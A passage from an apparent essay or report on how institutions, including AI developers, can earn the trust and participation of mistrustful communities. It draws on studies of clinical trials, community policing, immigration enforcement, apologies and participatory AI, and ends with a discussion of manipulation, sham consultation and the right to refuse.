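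Nobody in the experiment joined a trial, and patients' wish to ask a doctor, perhaps the outcome closest to a practical step, did not clearly increase. Alsan and colleagues also acknowledge that they drew attention to who had taken part before, which patients might not otherwise have considered. An invitation that doesn't mention this would probably have less effect.

Lasting arrangements may break the cycle of mistrust and low participation. HIV researchers involved affected communities from the design of a trial onwards and chose sites in and around hospitals that serve many poor patients. Black patients are well represented in HIV trials but poorly represented in cancer trials. The two fields differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

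In the model, a drug company that recruits more Black patients bears the whole cost, but other companies share the benefit when those patients become more willing to join later trials. AI developers could face the same problem. If one spent years building a good relationship with a mistrustful community, its competitors might find it easier to recruit annotators there, so no single company would have enough reason to make the effort.

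### Visits and public meetings

A single friendly conversation can improve people's opinion of the police for at least three weeks. Peyton, Sierra-Arévalo and Rand (2019, *A field experiment on community policing and police legitimacy*) invited 49,757 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, to take an opinion survey, and 2,013 completed it. They randomly chose half of the respondents' households for a surprise visit by a uniformed officer. The officer said nobody was in trouble, talked for about ten minutes, asked for views on policing and the neighbourhood, and left a card with a mobile number.

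Three days after the visits, people who had spoken to an officer scored about 7 points higher than comparable people on a 100-point scale of attitudes to the police. Their attitudes were still clearly better after 21 days, when the study ended. At three days the gain was about 11 points among Black residents and 6 among white residents, and it was largest among people who had thought worst of the police.

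The effect on behaviour is unknown, because Peyton and colleagues measured cooperation only by asking people how willing they were to help the police. This stated willingness rose less than opinions of the police's performance and legitimacy. Officers reached only 412 of the 1,007 people they were meant to visit, so the average gain across everyone on the list was nearer 3 points than 7. Only 4% of the invited voters had completed the first survey, so the study may have missed the most mistrustful residents.

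A much larger set of trials found almost no benefit. *Community policing does not build citizen trust in police or reduce crime* (Blair, Weinstein and colleagues, 2021) describes trials run with police in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda. In randomly chosen areas, officers were supposed to hold public meetings, patrol more on foot and deal with problems residents raised. The programmes reached about 9 million people and lasted 6 to 17 months. Afterwards the researchers interviewed 18,382 residents.

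Residents did not clearly become more likely to report crimes, give tips or report abuse by officers in any of the six places. Their overall opinion of the police rose by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, a tiny change that could be due to chance. In Liberia and Pakistan, people came to think considerably better of the police's intentions but reported no more crime. In Uganda, police records showed more crime in the areas with the programme. Blair and colleagues suspect that residents there were reporting more of it, but the residents' own answers did not confirm this.

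The researchers think the programmes failed mainly because the police could not or would not act on what they heard. Commanders in the Philippines told officers that murder, drugs and a local insurgency mattered more than the problems residents brought to them. In Pakistan the law barred the police from dealing with many common complaints, such as domestic abuse and harassment, and they followed up fewer than a quarter of the problems residents had selected at meetings. Police forces also kept transferring the officers who ran the programmes and the leaders who supported them, and had little money for solving problems. Officers held many meetings but hardly increased foot patrols.

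The two studies may be compatible. Peyton and colleagues measured the opinions of people who had just had a private conversation, while Blair and colleagues surveyed whole communities months later. In the five countries with attendance figures, 6% to 35% of residents said they had attended a meeting. If 15% of residents attended and each rated the police 7 points higher as a result, the community's average would rise by only about 1 point. Neither study tested what happens when an institution asks people for their views and then reliably acts on them.

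### Changing what the institution does

More people in Dallas reported crimes after the federal government narrowed its immigration enforcement. Under an earlier programme, Secure Communities, police sent the fingerprints of everyone they arrested to federal immigration officials, who could seek to detain people for immigration offences alone. Many immigrants feared that any contact with the police could expose them or a relative. In July 2015 the government introduced the Priority Enforcement Program, which focused on people convicted of serious crimes.

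*The effect of immigration enforcement on crime reporting* (Jácome, 2022) compared crime reports by Hispanic and non-Hispanic people in the same neighbourhoods before and after the change. Reports of violent and property crime by Hispanic people rose by about 4% relative to reports by others. That is 0.6 extra reports per neighbourhood every three months, or about 1,200 across the city in the year and a half before the programme ended.

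The rise could also mean that more Hispanic people had become victims, but police records give some evidence against this. Hispanic offenders often commit crimes against Hispanic victims, but the Hispanic share of suspects and arrests stayed about the same. Population and school figures showed no sudden influx of Hispanic residents either.

Jácome inferred greater trust from the increase in reports but did not measure it. People may have trusted the police no more than before but thought that calling had become safer. An institution that wants more reports may not need to know which explanation is right, because the same reform could both build trust and make people feel safer reporting.

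Research on the introduction of Secure Communities, summarised in NBER's *Increased Immigration Enforcement and the Public Safety of Hispanics*, found the reverse effect. Using a national survey of crime victims, Felipe Gonçalves, Elisa Jácome and Emily Weisburst found that Hispanic victims were 30% less likely to report a crime after the programme began. This fall is much larger than the 4% rise in Dallas, but the two figures come from different kinds of data, so comparing them does not show how much of the lost reporting returned.

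*Community Engagement and Public Safety* (2026) adds that the fall in reporting led to more crime, and estimates that when victims report 10% fewer crimes, offenders commit 7.9% more. The count of reported crimes did not change because people reported a smaller share of a larger number of crimes. The same mechanism could have hidden part of the improvement in Dallas, if greater willingness to report discouraged offenders and left fewer crimes to report.

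For AI, the nearest equivalents to the Dallas reform would be for a company to stop threatening outside testers with legal action, or for a regulator to stop giving the companies concerned the names of people who report problems. These changes would reduce the risk of coming forward, even for people who still disliked the institution. They would do less for people who expect the institution to ignore them, since the Dallas reform worked by reducing fear.

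### Acknowledgements and apologies

A large randomised trial found no sign that acknowledging racial injustice made health advice more effective. For *Effect of Physician-Delivered COVID-19 Public Health Messages and Messages Acknowledging Racial Inequity*, Torres, Ogbu-Nwobodo and colleagues (2021) showed videos to 20,460 Black and white American adults without a college education in August and September 2020. Either a Black or a white doctor delivered the messages. Some of the messages also covered the American Medical Association's acknowledgement that racial injustice threatens public health, according to the Harvard Gazette's *COVID messages from doctors change behavior across racial lines* (2021).

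The doctors' videos improved viewers' knowledge of COVID-19 and led them to look for more information. Viewers also reported taking slightly more precautions, though this change could have been due to chance. Torres and colleagues found that the effects did not differ between Black and white viewers or between versions of the message.

The result does not rule out a benefit from a real apology, which, unlike a statement that racism harms health, admits what the speaker's own institution did. The American Medical Association had excluded Black doctors, and in 2008 its president apologised to them. Cedric Bright, a physician who spoke at the National Academies workshop on medical mistrust, called this a poignant moment because it confirmed that the exclusion had been deliberate and that those excluded had not imagined it. An apology can have that value even if nobody changes their behaviour.

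Research on policing gives some support to gestures of reconciliation. *Authorities and Communities* (O'Brien and Tyler, 2020) reports three experiments showing that authorities can increase voluntary cooperation through public efforts to build trust with a community. An earlier review, *Rebuilding trust between police & communities through procedural justice & reconciliation* (O'Brien and Tyler, 2019), recommends combining such gestures with real improvements in how officers treat people.

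That advice fits the results from real cities, where gestures alone have had little visible effect. Crime reporting did not recover after Derek Chauvin's conviction, and Blair and colleagues found no increase when police held meetings but seldom followed up. An apology from an AI company would probably do the most if it came with a change contributors could check, such as a published record of what happened to their complaints.

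### Recruitment in participatory AI

In participatory AI projects, people a system will affect help design or build it. For *RelAItionship Building* (2025), Kim, Balloli and colleagues reviewed how 37 such projects found participants and interviewed five people who run them. The projects mostly recruited a system's future users or people who would supply its data. One project that built a tool for health-care workers left out patients because they were hard to involve and less directly connected to the tool.

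The researchers usually made the first approach, often through an organisation that already worked with the community. Interviewees used these organisations because they lacked the time, money or training to approach people directly, and because some communities had bad experiences of universities. One described working "in the wake of whatever the university that you work at has done".

Unsolicited messages had mixed results. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits, and none agreed to collaborate. Another interviewee thought some refusals reflected mistrust of researchers and their institutions, although people are also busy. Suggestions for improving the response included showing examples of past projects, emphasising pay and explaining why the group's contribution would matter.

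A partner organisation can lend a project some of its reputation, but it may also narrow the range of people who take part. Its active members could be more trusting, or more interested in the subject, than others in the community. The interviewee who described universities' reputations also said that researchers who rely on personal contacts keep hearing from people with the same interests.

The review describes common practice but does not establish which methods work. Kim, Balloli and colleagues did not compare acceptance rates across methods, and many projects had not recorded how they recruited. They approached ten researchers they already knew of, and five agreed to an interview. They did not interview community members, who could have explained why some people refuse.

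They recommend building long relationships with communities, creating institutions that connect researchers with local groups, and keeping better records of recruitment. Other works discussed earlier recommend or describe further measures without testing whether these change who takes part:

| Measure | Position in AI | Closest evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting through a trusted organisation | Common in participatory projects | More patients joined a biobank when their own clinic invited them, but the difference could be due to chance |
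| Anonymity | The French site compar:IA asks for no names | The trials above did not vary it |
| Legal protection for outside testers | Longpre and others have proposed it | Crime reports rose in Dallas when reporting became safer |
| Telling people what their contribution changed | California requires updates for some employees who report dangers | Police in Pakistan rarely followed up, and reporting did not rise |
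| A binding say in decisions | Coyne argues for it where raters represent the public | The trials above did not vary it |

A developer could test the first of these measures cheaply by sending half of its invitations in its own name and half through a community organisation, with the same task and pay, and counting who accepts. It could test the fourth by telling a random half of its past contributors what it had done with their ratings before inviting everyone back. If more of the informed half returned, that would be evidence that the measure changes behaviour, although the test would leave out people who had refused from the start.

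### Is it manipulative to raise trust?

People may drop precautions they still need if an institution wins their trust without deserving it. The New Haven visits show this risk. A ten-minute chat with an officer does not change how police make arrests, and it is a poor reason to want less supervision of them. Yet people who had one became more supportive of hiring extra officers. Three days after the visits, they were also slightly less supportive of body cameras, which allow the public to check what officers do. That drop was no longer clear after 21 days, and 95% of residents had supported the cameras beforehand.

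Rueben Warren advised institutions to become trustworthy before asking for trust. He also told the National Academies workshop that "persuasion is never right or appropriate" and that institutions should offer only encouragement and information.

One reply is that people sometimes mistrust an institution more than it deserves and are worse off as a result. The Oakland clinic offered free and useful tests, and the researchers had asked its doctors to encourage every man to accept them. Someone who learned of a health problem in time to treat it would have little reason to object to having been persuaded. It is also hard to distinguish encouragement from persuasion.

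A more practical test is whether a measure would work less well for an organisation that meant to exploit people. A photo of a Black scientist or an attractive face would probably raise interest in a badly run study as much as in a good one. Information about who took part in a drug trial passes if it is true, because it helps readers judge whether the drug will work for them. The Dallas reform also passes, since residents would eventually have noticed if immigration officers had kept detaining the same people as before.

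By this standard, an AI company may tell annotators that it deletes their personal data if it does so and lets outsiders check. It is less justified in hiring a respected local figure to vouch for it if that person neither knows how the company behaves nor has any influence over its conduct. Hiring people from the community to run the project is a less clear case, because their presence might reassure others before there is any evidence of better treatment, but it could also lead to better treatment.

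Some trials of trust have relied on concealment. Peyton and colleagues hid the connection between their survey and the police visits, and the cancer centre in St Louis invited patients to a survey that did not exist. Concealment helps researchers observe natural reactions. But if people who already suspected an AI company of deceiving them found out that it had used concealment in a trial, their suspicions would be confirmed.

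### When consultation is only for show

Critics of participatory AI use the term "participation washing" for consultation that serves the organisers at the participants' expense. Kim, Balloli and colleagues describe the charge as being that organisers use people's involvement to make undemocratic decisions look as if people consented to them. Participants may find this hard to recognise at the time, because sincere and empty consultations can involve the same meetings and questionnaires.

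Consultation can also become empty without anyone planning it. In Pakistan, a community policing officer told Blair and colleagues that he took residents' problems to the head of his station, who ignored the agreed actions and gave him other work. Only officers with no power to act had listened to the residents. An AI company could easily make the same mistake if its outreach staff consult the public while its engineers and executives make the decisions.

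Organisers can reply that they cannot promise to do everything people ask, because requests conflict and some are illegal or too expensive. Projects can also help participants in unexpected ways. Three of the five people whom Kim, Balloli and colleagues interviewed had built systems that their non-profit partners no longer used. But across all the projects the interviewees discussed, some partners had gained funding, better ways to collect data or a better understanding of AI.

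Such benefits are real, but they do not satisfy someone who took part to influence a decision. Organisers can do better by saying beforehand which decisions are still open, and publishing afterwards what people asked for, what changed and why they rejected the rest. OpenAI went some way towards this when it changed parts of its Model Spec in response to its survey. Critics could still object that the company chose the questions and made the final decisions. Publishing the reasons would not remove that objection, but it would help people judge whether to take part next time.

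### Refusal as a legitimate choice

People with good reason to mistrust a company are sensible to decline its invitation to take part. Refusing can also give them some bargaining power, because people with no vote on a company's decisions can still withhold their work and data. Taking part also places demands on people, even when the organisers mean well. One interviewee in the participatory AI study argued that researchers should consider whether a community group has the capacity to take part and whether a project would burden it unduly.

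The main counterargument is that refusal can harm people who did not refuse. If most of a group does not rate or test a chatbot, the developer learns less about what the whole group wants and which faults affect it. Research on Secure Communities shows that such harm can be serious. When Hispanic victims reported fewer crimes, offenders committed more crimes against Hispanic people, including those who would have called the police.

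This is a good reason for institutions to remove the causes of refusal, but a much weaker reason to pressure individuals, because the victims did not create the policy that frightened them. The argument is also stronger for reports of danger than for ratings, because an unreported fault may injure the next user, while a company that lacks one person's ratings can usually ask someone else or pay more.

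A developer can respect refusals and still learn from them. It can count people who declined separately from people it never reached, ask those who declined one optional question about their reasons, and publish the figures with its dataset. It can also let an independent body collect ratings or reports from people who object to the company but not to the task. It should stop asking after a clear refusal, since repeated requests would suggest that it had not taken the answer seriously.

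It is harder to say whether a developer may use an AI model to imitate the people who refused. Those people might object to having opinions attributed to them after they had declined to give any. The developer could reply that its chatbot will affect them anyway, so a careful guess is better than ignoring them. That is a reasonable defence if the developer uses the guesses to look for harm, for example to check whether the chatbot insults members of the group, but it would not justify telling the public that the group had been consulted.
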